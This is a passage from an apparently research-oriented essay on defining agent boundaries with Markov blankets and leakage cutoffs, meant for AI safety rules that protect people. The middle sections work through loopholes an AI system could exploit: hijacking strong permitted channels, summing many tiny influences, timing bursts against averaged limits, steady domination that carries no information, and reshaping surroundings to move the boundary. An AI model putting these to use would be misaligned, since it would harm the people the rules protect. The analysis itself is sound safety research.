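Physicists study the same question by asking how quickly leakage falls as a buffer, the layer of material separating an inner region from the rest of a system, gets wider. Chen and Grover (2026), in *Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian*, distinguish cases with very different consequences for a cutoff.

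In some systems at thermal equilibrium whose parts interact only over a short range, leakage is exactly zero once the buffer is wider than that range. This can be true even if distant parts are strongly correlated, because the buffer accounts for the correlation. Any cutoff then gives a boundary no wider than the interaction range.

In other systems leakage falls exponentially. If w is the width of the buffer and L₀ is a constant that sets the strength of the leak, then

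L(w) ≈ L₀ · exp(−w/ξ), so the width needed is w ≈ ξ · ln(L₀/ε)

The constant ξ is the Markov length. Making the cutoff ten times stricter widens the boundary by about 2.3 Markov lengths, whatever the original cutoff. The choice of cutoff therefore has a modest effect if the Markov length is short.

Leakage can also fall as a power of the width:

L(w) ≈ L₀ · w^(−α), so the width needed is w ≈ (L₀/ε)^(1/α)

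Now a stricter cutoff multiplies the width instead of adding to it. With α = 2, a cutoff ten times stricter makes the boundary about 3.2 times as wide, and one a thousand times stricter makes it about 32 times as wide. In three dimensions, the number of variables grows roughly with the cube of the width. Chen and Grover show that certain systems with zero leakage develop this kind of long tail when pushed slightly out of equilibrium. These systems are at a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, so the result does not establish that organisms have such tails.

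The best boundary can also move over time even when the cutoff or size penalty stays the same. In *Universal Scaling of Conditional Mutual Information in Classical Stochastic Dynamics*, Wang, Liang and Yang (2026) studied particles that hop along a line and mostly destroy each other in pairs when they meet. As the survivors spread out, the Markov length grows with the square root of time, while the overall strength of the leakage between two small regions falls. A boundary chosen with a fixed cutoff could therefore widen and then shrink.

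### Agents that move

So far the variables have been fixed in place, but people and animals move. Demski's *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (November 2023) presents an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat that a Markov blanket can't move with them.

The argument starts with a model in which each variable describes a small region of space at a particular time. A Markov blanket in this model is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows what will happen. Such a set can track an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path, but most agents react to what they meet, so their path is uncertain. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump in either of two directions. A fixed set must either include both paths, and so enclose some empty air, or leave out some of the grasshopper.

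Learning which way the grasshopper jumped does not help, because a blanket describes the model's probabilities before that information arrives. A fixed region can also enclose a lot of empty air. Someone who walks at five kilometers an hour could be anywhere within five kilometers after an hour, so a fixed region certain to contain them covers about 79 square kilometers.

A cutoff or a penalty could shrink this region by leaving out places the person is unlikely to visit. Because leakage is an average over possible histories, a rarely visited place adds little to it. The cutoff or penalty setting would then determine how unlikely a path must be for the boundary to exclude it, and a person who took such a path would end up outside their own boundary.

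John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument relies on too narrow a notion of a blanket. The variables in a blanket can be any quantities that screen off one side from the other, including quantities calculated from the model's basic variables. "The temperature of the grasshopper's surface" is one such quantity, and it refers to the surface wherever the surface is. The reply persuaded Demski to withdraw his thesis.

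Wentworth himself thought the simplest version still lacked an account of where the agent is. Demski worried that quantities defined so freely might lose their connection to cause and effect, which Critch needs in order to separate perceptions from actions. Critch's own definition already allows variables this flexible. Biehl's thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) earlier looked for structures that can differ from one possible history to another.

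Freely defined variables create a new problem for the size penalty and for any cutoff that counts variables. Someone could define one variable as "the complete state of everything outside". It would have size one and leave no leakage, which brings back the trivial blanket with the smallest possible penalty. To prevent this, the penalty has to increase with how much a variable contains or how complicated its definition is.

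Beck and Ramstead take this kind of approach. They consider the usual definition of a blanket "too expansive to be of practical use", and allowing blankets to move adds many more candidates. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment. An element's label can change over time, but not directly between inside and environment. The algorithm favors labels that give a simple description of how the whole system behaves. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the labels followed the flame as it moved through the material.

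A preference for simplicity sometimes still produced different boundaries for the same system. Beck and Ramstead also simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball striking one end of a hanging row makes the ball at the other end swing out. The most common solution treated the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary balls as its environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly around collisions. The second most common solution treated the stationary balls as the boundary and the moving balls at the two ends as the object and the environment.

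## Does a larger boundary protect a person more or less?

The answer depends on which rule an AI system must follow. A no-touch rule forbids the system from altering any variable in the boundary or inside it. An infiltration rule forbids the system from influencing the inside except through the boundary. A larger boundary puts more of the world off limits under a no-touch rule, but it opens more permitted routes to the inside under an infiltration rule.

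Writers on boundaries tend not to distinguish between these rules. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* uses an infiltration rule, defining boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets. Critch's formula is also an infiltration rule, since it does not count a change to the passive boundary as infiltration. But Critch also writes that a corrigible AI system must not mess with a person's "perceptions, actions, or viscera" in a way that reduces their autonomy. Perceptions are the passive boundary, so this is closer to a no-touch rule.

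davidad's remark that his plan could not stop people dying of cancer also fits a no-touch rule better. Doctors can reach a tumor with a pill or an injection, and if the mouth and skin are part of the boundary, an infiltration rule might allow both. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes the same remark and warns that an AI system following only a finite list of prohibitions, such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries", could produce a dystopia.

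### The five switches under each rule

In the previous section's example, five registers inside a system copied five switches outside it with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. Now suppose that an AI can set the switches, and that "touching" a variable means setting it directly.

| Cutoff ε (bits) | Switches in the boundary | No-touch rule forbids setting | Infiltration rule forbids using | Infiltration left (bits) |
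|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | The registers only | All five switches | 1.66 |
| 1 | First | The registers and switch 1 | Switches 2 to 5 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | First two | The registers and switches 1 and 2 | Switches 3 to 5 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | First three | The registers and switches 1 to 3 | Switches 4 and 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | First four | The registers and switches 1 to 4 | Switch 5 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | All five | Everything | No switch | 0 |

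As the cutoff gets stricter, the no-touch rule forbids more and the infiltration rule forbids less. The strongest switch enters the boundary first because adding it removes the most leakage, so it is the first switch that the no-touch rule forbids and the first that the infiltration rule permits. With a cutoff of 0.3 bits, the infiltration rule lets the AI system set switches 1 and 2 freely but forbids it from setting switch 5, although switch 5 affects its register only 1% of the time.

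This is partly reasonable, because many of the strongest channels into a healthy person are their senses, and most people want others to be able to talk to them. But the calculation measures only how strong a channel is. Suppose someone's pacemaker accepts commands by radio. The radio signal has a strong effect on the heart, so a strict cutoff would put the signal in the passive boundary. An AI system that sent a command to stop the heart would then be using a permitted channel.

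A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly complained that the infiltration rule offers little comfort, because it assures you only that an attacker can hijack you only through channels you already knew were open to attack.

At the trivial limit, the boundary contains everything outside the person. A no-touch rule then forbids the AI system to do anything. Even a calculation would break the rule, because the system's own computer is outside the person and therefore part of the boundary. Under an infiltration rule, nothing is a violation, because no environment is left for influence to leak in from.

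A no-touch rule could also cover indirect effects. All five switches would then be off limits at every cutoff, because setting any of them sometimes changes a register. Such a rule would stop an AI system from harming people through their surroundings, but also from speaking to them, since speech changes what goes on in the brain. A larger boundary would still forbid everything that a smaller one inside it forbids.

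If the boundary grows inward instead of outward, by absorbing the first register, the protected region and the no-touch rule stay the same. The infiltration rule becomes weaker because the first switch now affects only the boundary. Infiltration falls from 1.66 bits to 0.76, just as it does when the boundary absorbs the first switch.

But a stricter cutoff can also remove parts of the existing boundary. Suppose two registers copy two switches exactly, and a display outside shows both settings three-quarters of the time and is otherwise blank. With a cutoff of 0.6 bits, the display alone is enough, since it leaves 0.5 bits of leakage. A cutoff of 0.1 bits requires both switches, and the boundary then excludes the display because it adds no information beyond the switches. Under a no-touch rule, the stricter cutoff therefore allows the AI system to change the display.

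### Trusted and untrusted inputs

Computer security has a close counterpart to infiltration. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, consider a program that takes inputs from a trusted user and from an untrusted attacker. They define contamination as the information about the untrusted inputs that reaches the trusted outputs:

C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in)

Here U_in is the attacker's input, T_in is the user's input, and T_out is the output the user relies on. If U_in is the present environment, T_in is the present viscera and boundary, and T_out is the viscera and active boundary one step later, this is Critch's infiltration at a single time step.

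An older security requirement, noninterference, forbids any such influence. Clarkson and Schneider instead measure contamination, because people may accept a program that lets a little through. For example, a system might combine readings from trusted and untrusted sensors as long as the untrusted ones can't corrupt the result too much.

In these terms, moving a variable from the environment into the passive boundary relabels an untrusted input as trusted, so measured contamination falls. But a security engineer trusts an input because of who controls it. When the boundary is set by a cutoff, an input becomes trusted because it has a strong influence, which would usually lead an engineer to guard it more closely.

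### Does the decision rule survive?

Critch has a reply to part of this, because low infiltration is only one of his conditions. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* also requires that the system's decision rule keep describing it accurately. A description error measures how far the rule's predictions are from what the system does, and Critch combines these errors over time. The combined error can stay small only if infiltration is low and the system's own choices don't make the rule inaccurate later. A matching condition requires the surroundings to stay hospitable enough for the system to continue.

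This helps with lethal acts. If the boundary is large enough to include a poison in someone's drink, a decision rule could correctly predict that the person will die at the next step. Infiltration would then be zero, but no decision-making would remain afterward.

It also covers some harms that involve no contact with the person. One reader of *Protecting agent boundaries* pointed out in a comment that someone could wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun, without touching anyone's boundary. A no-touch rule limited to direct contact would probably allow this. The sun would usually be outside the boundary, because the light and heat at a person's eyes and skin screen it off. Critch's condition would count blocking out the sun as a failure, since nobody's decision rule would survive for long.

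The condition protects a person much less against control that leaves them alive. Once the first switch is in the boundary, "copy switch 1 with probability 90%" is a perfect decision rule for the first register, even if the AI system sets the switch at every step. Critch says that description error measures how well a rule predicts the system, not how well the system makes decisions. Someone who reliably does whatever a persuasive machine suggests could therefore score as well as someone who thinks things through.

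Critch could exclude this by accepting only certain decision rules, such as those that update on evidence and choose options that serve the person's goals. He mentions such a rule as an example but leaves the choice open, and he gives no figure for how much damage to a rule's accuracy is too much.

### Fixing the senses in advance

Another reply is to define the passive boundary as the ordinary senses before measuring anything. davidad's definition of piercing comes close to this. In his comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he wrote that sound and physical contact are not fundamentally different. He distinguishes influences by whether they follow the usual flow of information through the senses.

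Suppose switches 2 and 3 stand for someone's eyes and ears, and switch 1 for the radio link to their pacemaker. If people fix the passive boundary as switches 2 and 3, the radio link stays off limits however strong it is, because the cutoff no longer determines the boundary. Infiltration is then 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.96 bits, and the rule applies to all of it instead of excluding most of it by definition.

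Defining the boundary with a list of senses protects the person better, but an outsider could then no longer find the boundary just by measuring information, because somebody has to write the list. People's senses also differ. A cochlear implant delivers sound to the hearing nerve as electrical pulses, so a list written for most people might count ordinary conversation with its wearer as infiltration.

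A fixed list also can't distinguish good influences from bad ones that use the same channel. One reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary, since cells generally let viruses in rather than having their membranes punctured. If it does, the reader asked how taking in nutrients differs, without appealing to the cell's preferences. A superhuman persuader poses the same problem for people, as davidad conceded when discussing advertising.

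### Which parts are active and which are passive?

A no-touch rule protects the active and passive parts of the boundary equally. An infiltration rule does not, because it counts outside influence on a person's actions as infiltration, but not influence on their perceptions. A stranger who grabs and moves someone's hand is therefore infiltrating only if the hand belongs to the active boundary. If it belongs to the passive boundary, the movement counts as something the person perceives.

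Garrabrant, in a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, agreed with most of the post but objected to this division. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that carries all the information from the environment. The two parts would together cover the boundary, but they could overlap.

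Critch answered that his wording already allowed the active part to be somewhat passive and the passive part somewhat active. He wrote that once someone has split the boundary into many fine features, the Shapley value can measure how much the viscera and the environment control each one. Each feature then goes to whichever side controls it more, with no overlap and nothing left out.

Garrabrant admitted he had been responding to an old draft, but didn't fully accept the answer. He granted that the answer produces a division by definition, but thought it "not obvious these are natural categories". Some features would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither, depending on how strictly one uses "controlled".

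The Shapley value averages what a contributor adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Critch doesn't say how to measure control, but one way is by bits of prediction. Suppose the viscera alone predict 0.6 bits of an arm's movement, the environment alone predicts 0.3, and together they predict 1. The viscera's share is then

½ × 0.6 + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65 bits

The environment gets the remaining 0.35 of the credit, so the arm is part of the active boundary. Garrabrant's worry is clearest when a feature records only whether one bit inside matches one bit outside. Each side then gets exactly half the credit, because predicting the feature at all requires both bits, which together predict it completely.

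The method has a more serious problem when an AI system is one of the influences, because the system could make its control of someone's body permissible by exercising enough of it. Suppose it guides the person's arm so often that the two figures swap, and the environment alone now predicts 0.6 bits and the viscera alone 0.3. The environment's share becomes 0.65, and the arm is reclassified as part of the passive boundary. Moving the person's arm then no longer counts as infiltration, and the person's own efforts to move it start to count as exfiltration.

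### Many small influences

An AI system that pursues a goal as effectively as it can will tend to use whatever its rule allows, and small influences are an obvious choice. With a size penalty of λ = 0.1, every switch that contributes less than 0.1 bits stays outside the boundary. If there were 1,000 such switches, each sharing 0.0005 bits with its own register, together they would carry 0.5 bits. That is as much as the second-strongest switch in the example, which is inside the boundary under the same penalty.

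A no-touch rule that covers only direct contact would let an AI system set all 1,000 switches. An infiltration rule would forbid this if it limited the total influence, but not if it allowed each influence below, say, 0.001 bits. The chance that at least one register copies its switch is about 39% in a given step and over 99% across ten steps.

The same thing can happen when the influences come from different systems. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* imagined an AI system that adds a little toxic gas to the atmosphere. One such system might be harmless, but a billion of them could make the planet uninhabitable.

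Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about groups of people, has a well-established way to handle small effects that accumulate. It limits the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any published result. These factors multiply, so 100 releases that could each change a probability by 1% could together change it by a factor of about 2.7. Organizations that use the method therefore set a limit on the total effect, called a "privacy budget", and stop answering questions when they reach it. A similar budget for infiltration would have to cover every AI system that affects a person.

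Adding up separate measurements can also give the wrong total. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that reveals whichever bits of an untrusted number the user selects. If a user asks for the last bit and then for the last two, the measurements add up to three bits, but the user has learned only two, because the second answer includes the bit already revealed.

Adding up separate measurements can also underestimate the leak, which is the dangerous error. In the earlier example of a register that records whether two switches match, measuring each switch alone would miss the whole leak. Getting the right total requires measuring each influence given all those already counted.

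### Brief crossings and slow ones

As the first section showed, an average over time can make a brief leak look tiny, and an AI system could exploit this. Suppose a rule allows an average of 0.01 bits per step, measured over a day of one-second steps. The system could cause no infiltration for most of the day and then use the whole allowance of 864 bits in one second. Even a limit a hundred times stricter would allow 8.6 bits in that second, and a single bit can be enough to decide whether someone lives.

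A maximum of 0.01 bits per step would prevent this, but the system could still use the same 864 bits over the day by using 0.01 bits at every step. A discounted average counts later crossings less, so the system can meet the limit by waiting. With a discount of 1% per step and a limit of 0.001 bits, a one-bit crossing breaks the limit at the first step but not 230 steps (less than four minutes) later.

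Security researchers met this problem with covert channels, hidden routes for getting information out of a secure computer system. They traditionally judged a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough, and they add a "small message criterion".

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from those that only a high, continuous rate can compromise. A person is vulnerable in both ways. One signal to a pacemaker could kill them, while manipulation might take months of conversation. A rule that uses only a maximum or only an average would handle one of these dangers poorly.

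Averaging over possible histories causes a related problem, as with the undetectable poison in the second section, because it gives little weight to the rare case in which the poison is present. Clarkson and Schneider also define contamination for a single run of a program, and that measure would give this case full weight. They suggest that a monitor could use the single-run measure while a program runs, and that the average is better suited to checking a program beforehand.

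### Control that carries no information

An AI system can also control something completely without sharing any information with it. The first switch shared 0.9 bits with its register because it was equally likely to be on or off. If an AI system keeps the switch on 99% of the time, and the probabilities used to measure infiltration reflect this, the shared information falls to about 0.07 bits. If the system never turns the switch off, the shared information falls to zero, because an observer who learns the switch's setting learns nothing new.

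The register still copies the AI system's choice 90% of the time. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, so it is zero for an influence that never varies. If a prison guard keeps a door locked every day, the lock largely determines the prisoner's movements but has no mutual information with them. Any infiltration rule that uses probabilities from a world already under an AI system's control could therefore count steady domination as no infiltration.

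The same problem can weaken a no-touch rule. A switch that never changes adds nothing to the boundary, so whoever next draws the boundary will leave the switch out, and the AI system may then touch it.

Other measures in computer security are based on what an attacker could do rather than what the attacker usually does. Clarkson and Schneider report that Newsome, McCamant and Song measure an attacker's influence by the logarithm of the number of different outputs the attacker could produce. If a register always copied its switch, this measure would give one bit even for an attacker who never turned the switch off. Causal definitions of a boundary also avoid the zero score, because they are based on what would happen if someone set the switch differently.

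### Changing where the next boundary falls

If people redraw the boundary as circumstances change, an AI system can change what its rule forbids by altering the surroundings. In the previous section's example, 100 distant switches worth 0.0005 bits each brought the fourth switch inside the boundary at a cutoff of 0.1 bits.

Suppose an AI system under a no-touch rule is trying to gain control of the fourth switch, which is inside the boundary. The rule allows it to hold 20 of the distant switches still, because they are outside. Doing so lowers the leakage for a three-switch boundary from 0.11 bits to 0.10, which meets the cutoff. When the boundary is next drawn, it leaves out the fourth switch, and the system may then set that switch without ever having touched a protected variable.

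Under an infiltration rule, the system would benefit from noisier surroundings, rather than the quieter ones that help it under a no-touch rule. If the 100 distant switches start out motionless, the boundary contains only the first three switches and the fourth is off limits. The system could make the distant switches flip at random, each adding only 0.0005 bits of infiltration. Leakage would rise above the cutoff, the fourth switch would join the passive boundary, and influence through it would count as perception. A size penalty would block both maneuvers, because the fourth switch's inclusion would depend on its own 0.05 bits.

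*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* gives a less artificial reason to expect boundaries to move. The post treats a person's viscera as the things they can safely assume won't change, which is looser than Critch's definition. Your hand is normally part of your viscera, but perhaps not while someone is threatening to cut it off with an axe. In a predictable, trusting environment, the viscera can extend well beyond the body and include expectations about how other people will behave. If so, an AI system could shrink someone's viscera by making their life less predictable, and a no-touch rule would then protect less of their life.

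*A necessary membrane formalism feature* expresses doubt that people could ever close all such gaps one at a time, because a clever AI system that wanted to hurt someone could find others. The post proposes extending a person's membrane to cover any decision by such a system to adopt preferences about that person. This would need something like a no-touch rule, under which adopting those preferences would cross the membrane. Under an infiltration rule, adding the system's preferences to the passive boundary would only make their influence on the person permissible.

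## How far does the boundary move in systems where it has been measured?

The switches and registers in the last two sections are invented, and invented numbers can make a boundary move a lot or not at all. Few researchers have measured how well a candidate boundary separates an inside from an outside. The most detailed figures come from Pearson's simulation of self-replicating chemical spots, and they are detailed enough to calculate how far a spot's boundary would move if the cutoff changed.

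### A spot and its edge

The simulated reaction involves two chemicals, a substrate that is steadily replenished and an activator that turns substrate into more activator and also decays. Under the right conditions, the activator gathers into spots that compete for substrate. Pearson ran the reaction on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and took 500 snapshots of one long run, which gave 96,315 observations of spots, many of them of the same spot at different times.

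A spot has no membrane, so Pearson had to define its edge. Software picked a threshold of activator concentration for each snapshot, counted everything above it as part of a spot, and then separated spots that touched. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels. The average activator concentration in a spot's core served as the inside, and the average in a 24-pixel-wide ring just beyond the edge served as the outside.

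As the first section reported, thin boundaries did a poor job of separating the core from the ring. Knowing the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the information shared by the core and ring, and knowing the flux (the flow of chemicals across the edge) increased the shared information.

The flux depends on both sides of the edge, which makes it what statisticians call a collider. In a separate set of 1,000 runs, Pearson sorted the spots into 20 groups by flux. In 17 of the groups, core and ring shared more information than they did across all the spots.

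Pearson also tried drawing the edge at one fixed concentration threshold for every snapshot, but conditioning on flux still raised the shared information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

### Thickening the boundary

Pearson then added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the boundary and measured how much information the core shared with a 24-pixel-wide shell just beyond the band. The calculation conditioned on the flux across the spot's edge and on six averages describing the band, three for each chemical.

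The table gives the leakage at each width. Pearson did not choose a cutoff or a size penalty, so the last three columns are calculated from the measurements and are not results of the experiment. The calculation models each spot as a disk of radius 21 pixels and considers only the widths listed.

| Band width (pixels) | Leakage (nats) | Cutoffs ε that select it (nats) | Penalties λ that select it (nats per pixel of width) | Area enclosed, relative to the spot |
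|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 or more | 0.0101 or more | 1 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.092 to just under 0.173 | 0.0075 to just under 0.0101 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.032 to just under 0.092 | 0.0040 to just under 0.0075 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 0.000 | Below 0.032 | Below 0.0040 | 4.6 |

Cutoffs of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 nats therefore select bands of 8, 16 and 24 pixels. Tightening the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 triples the width of the band and makes the enclosed area about 2.4 times as large. The boundary stops growing at 24 pixels. Pearson also tried bands of 40, 64 and 96 pixels, and the leakage stayed within measurement error of zero. Cutoffs of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same boundary, but the areas enclosed at 0.03 and 0.1 differ by nearly three times the size of the spot.

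That disagreement is large compared with the space available. An average snapshot contains about 193 spots, or one for every 5,400 pixels of the grid, and the spots cover about a quarter of the grid. With a 24-pixel band around each spot, each boundary would enclose about 6,400 pixels, so some boundaries would have to overlap. At a cutoff of 0.01 nats, a no-touch rule that protected every spot could leave very little of the grid that anyone may touch.

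With a size penalty, an engineer must also choose whether to penalize width, area or the number of variables. Suppose two engineers agree that a band 8 pixels wide should carry a penalty of 0.05 nats. One makes the penalty proportional to width and gets a band of 16 pixels. The other makes it proportional to area and gets a band of 8, because each additional pixel of width adds more area than the last. If an engineer penalized the number of variables instead, every band would carry the same penalty, since six averages describe a band of any width. The penalty would then affect only whether to include a band, and an engineer who found one worth including would choose a width of 24 pixels or more.

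### How far to trust these widths

The outside shell moves outward as the band gets thicker, from touching the spot with no band to starting more than a radius away with a band of 24 pixels. Distance alone weakens the connection between the spot and the shell. When Pearson conditioned only on flux, most of the remaining correlation between a spot and its surroundings lay within about one radius of the edge. Some of the fall in leakage would therefore have happened without any band, so the table probably overstates how much the band itself screens.

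The shell also covers only part of the outside. A faint correlation persisted as far out as Pearson measured, 19 to 20 radii from the edge. A cutoff on everything beyond the band would apply to all such influences combined, and a 24-pixel band might not meet it.

At a cutoff of 0.1 nats, a spot may not need a boundary at all. In the first test, core and ring shared only 0.075 nats when Pearson conditioned on nothing, which is already below the cutoff. The band test always conditioned on flux, which raises the figure, so it could not show that a spot needs no boundary. The two tests defined the outside slightly differently, but the difference between "no boundary" and "a band of 8 pixels" may come mostly from including the flux.

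With these data, nobody could tell whether a boundary met a very strict cutoff, such as 0.005 nats, because the estimates can be wrong by more than that. Conditional mutual information can't be negative, yet one of Pearson's estimates was −0.008 nats.

Errors can also make a poor boundary look good. In an earlier attempt, Pearson added averages of the substrate in seven shells around the spot to the boundary, and the leakage fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. But the shells lay inside the ring that represented the outside and predicted 86–92% of its variation, so the boundary was nearly a trivial blanket. Adding seven columns of random noise instead lowered the estimate to 0.046 nats. Random noise can't screen anything off, so this fall came from the estimation method, which becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. Someone could therefore meet a cutoff of 0.05 nats by adding noise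 to the boundary.

The band test used six averages at every width of 8 pixels or more, so this error is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.092 to 0.000. It could explain part of the first drop, when the averages were added.

### Empty patches have boundaries too

Pearson repeated the band test on disks the same size as the spots but placed in the gaps between them. These disks were easier to screen. A band of 8 pixels left 0.018 nats of leakage, compared with 0.092 for the spots, and a band of 16 pixels left none that the method could detect.

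At a cutoff of 0.05 nats, an empty patch needs a band of 8 pixels and a spot needs 16. At 0.01 nats, they need 16 and 24 pixels. Someone searching the grid for regions with thin, effective boundaries would pick the empty patches first. Pearson concludes that the screening comes from the chemical field, since any field with short-range influences would produce it, and that only the extra 8 pixels are due to the spots.

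This is evidence against the idea that an outsider could find agents by measuring shared information alone. Beck and Ramstead argue more generally that a blanket shows only that one could divide a system at that place, and that even a single microscopic element has one at any instant. Something else has to pick out the spots, and this experiment used the concentration of activator. Critch's definition would use the requirement that the system make decisions to keep itself going, which an empty patch of chemicals presumably doesn't meet.

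### When several agents count as one

Pearson knew where the spots were before measuring their boundaries. Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* describes a 2026 project, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, which aims to find agents in a complex system without assuming them in advance. Zarncke, founder of the German AI alignment nonprofit aintelope, hopes it will give regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what their designers say about them.

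The project's program starts with unlabeled measurements of many variables over time. So far its data come from simulations of simple agents in a shared environment. It works as follows:

1. Discard variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that variables sharing a lot of information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing up to ε of remaining mutual information.
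4. If the test fails, reduce N and start again from step 2.
5. Divide each successful cluster into senses, actions and an inside, and treat everything else as its environment.

The cutoff affects the number of agents in step 4. When a cluster leaks more than the cutoff allows, the program reduces the number of clusters rather than looking for a thicker boundary. This puts variables from different agents into the same cluster, where the leak between them no longer counts because it is internal.

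When ε was as low as was practical in the simulations, agents that interacted or drew on the same resources soon merged into one. Zarncke thinks this makes sense because such agents are not independent. He expects the boundaries of effective agents to be somewhat leaky.

A small example shows how the count can change. Ana and Ben share a kitchen, and Ben sometimes meets Carla. Suppose that once you know everyone's senses and actions, 0.08 bits still pass between Ana and Ben and 0.02 between Ben and Carla, and that these amounts add up. Ana then leaks 0.08 bits, Ben 0.10 and Carla 0.02.

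| Cutoff ε (bits) | Agents found |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| 0.02 to just under 0.10 | Ana with Ben, and Carla |
| Below 0.02 | All three together |

A cutoff of 0.15 would give three agents to protect, and a cutoff of 0.05 would give only two. Under the 0.05 cutoff, if Ben hits Ana, this happens inside a single boundary and no influence crosses it, so the assault has the same status as cancer in davidad's plan.

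The AI system could also end up inside the boundary. Someone who talks to an AI assistant all day shares a lot of information with it, so a program of this kind might well put the two in one cluster. A rule against infiltration would then not cover the assistant manipulating its user, and a no-touch rule would forbid the assistant from altering anything in the cluster, including itself.

### Copies

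The program also merged agents that did not interact. Solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in the same way counted as a single agent, and the blanket test confirmed the grouping. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first.

The panels merge because the program tracks only how variables change together. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which maps groups of AI agents by the information their internal states share, warns that a high measure of shared information may reflect direct interaction, indirect links, a common input or shared labels. For the panels, the common input is sunlight. People who work the same hours and read the same news also share inputs, though they differ in far more ways than solar panels do.

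You could separate the panels by covering one and checking whether the others change. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) defines individuals using this kind of test. The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same fixed rule based on the cells around them. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same contents, so no measurement of the contents can distinguish them. But changing one copy alters that copy's future and need not affect the other.

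This definition still needs a threshold, in bits, for how much of an individual's content may change from one step to the next and how much of a disturbance may reach another individual. Under one rule, the parity rule, a cell's next state depends on whether an odd number of its neighbors are on. Doubrovinski proved that under this rule a square pattern q cells wide splits into four separate individuals within q steps, and that the split persists over a range of thresholds whose width grows in proportion to q². For a large pattern, people could therefore choose very different thresholds and still count four individuals.

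No such result exists for the merging of interacting agents, which does not involve copies. Covering one solar panel shows that it is separate from the others, but intervening on Ben does affect Ana. The choice of ε still determines how much effect is enough to make them one agent.

### Choosing ε by prediction

Zarncke proposes choosing ε by "predictive regret", which is how far predictions of one side of the boundary, made from the other side, fall short of the best available predictions. This is meant to put the boundary where it best helps predict what the agent will do, even if some information leaks past it.

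This gives a reason for preferring one ε to another, but somebody still has to decide which predictions matter and how far ahead to make them. The answer also depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, including more variables never makes the best prediction worse, so nothing would stop the boundary from growing. With limited data, extra variables lead to errors, and the best place to stop depends on how much has been recorded. If one observer watched a person for a week and another watched the same person for a year, both could minimize regret and draw different boundaries.

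Short recordings are already a problem in the simulations because the program tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents so that their states would change often enough. Many things that matter to a real person, such as a working kidney or a locked front door, rarely change during a week of observation. Step 1 could discard them before anyone tested for a boundary.

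### Fixing the number of objects in advance

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, without using a leakage cutoff. It assumes that inside and environment interact only through the boundary, and searches for the labels that best fit the data. The score is higher for accurate descriptions and lower for complicated ones. Beck and Ramstead ran the search at least ten times on each system and kept the highest-scoring solution.

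Here the user tunes the model by choosing how many objects there may be, how many numbers describe the state of each part, and how many "roles" an element with a given label can play. In the simulation of a burning fuse, four numbers described the state of each part, and the solution used about seven of the 12 available roles. The most common solution labeled the flame as the object. Some runs instead labeled the burned stretch behind the flame as the object and the burning region as its boundary, but these solutions scored lower.

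Newton's cradle shows most clearly how much the labels can differ between the two common solutions described earlier, both of which the algorithm found for this system. Suppose the leftmost of the five balls is swinging while the other four hang nearly still. A no-touch rule based on the most common solution would protect only the swinging ball. A rule based on the second would protect only the other four, because that solution labels the still balls as the boundary and a ball swinging on the left as the environment. If the rightmost ball swings instead, the first rule would protect only that ball, while the second would protect all five.

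Beck and Ramstead also simulated particles that gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for 11 objects, gave each a simple description to encourage compact ones, and found five. These were the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane counted as one object before it grew rotating, tail-like structures and another afterward. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels, from nucleus to an intermediate part to membrane and back.

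This is a further kind of dependence, because agreement about leakage would not settle it. The number of objects and the simplicity of their descriptions also affect whether something counts as the same thing after it changes. A rule that protected the simple membrane by its label would stop applying once the membrane changed shape, even though most of the material was still there. Beck and Ramstead regard good labels as useful for prediction and data compression, and do not claim that their labels have deep metaphysical significance. Usefulness of this kind is a reasonable standard for physics but a weak basis for deciding whom an AI system must leave alone.

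### People

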